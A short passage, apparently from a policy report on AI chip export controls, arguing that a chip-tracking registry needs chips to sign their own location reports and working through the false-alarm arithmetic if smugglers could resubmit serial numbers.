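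The 95% detection rate depends on chips signing their own reports. If the holder's software sent a list of serial numbers instead, a smuggler could keep sending the numbers of chips that were no longer there. Suppose only 10% of the diverted chips then failed to report. The registry would raise 200 true alarms and 980 false ones, so only about 17% of its alarms would be true, and 1,800 diverted chips would look normal.

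An alarm could stop the next sale, though it would rarely bring a chip back from China. Company-1 allegedly bought $2.5 billion worth of servers over two years, so an alarm about the first missing shipment could have prevented many of the later ones.
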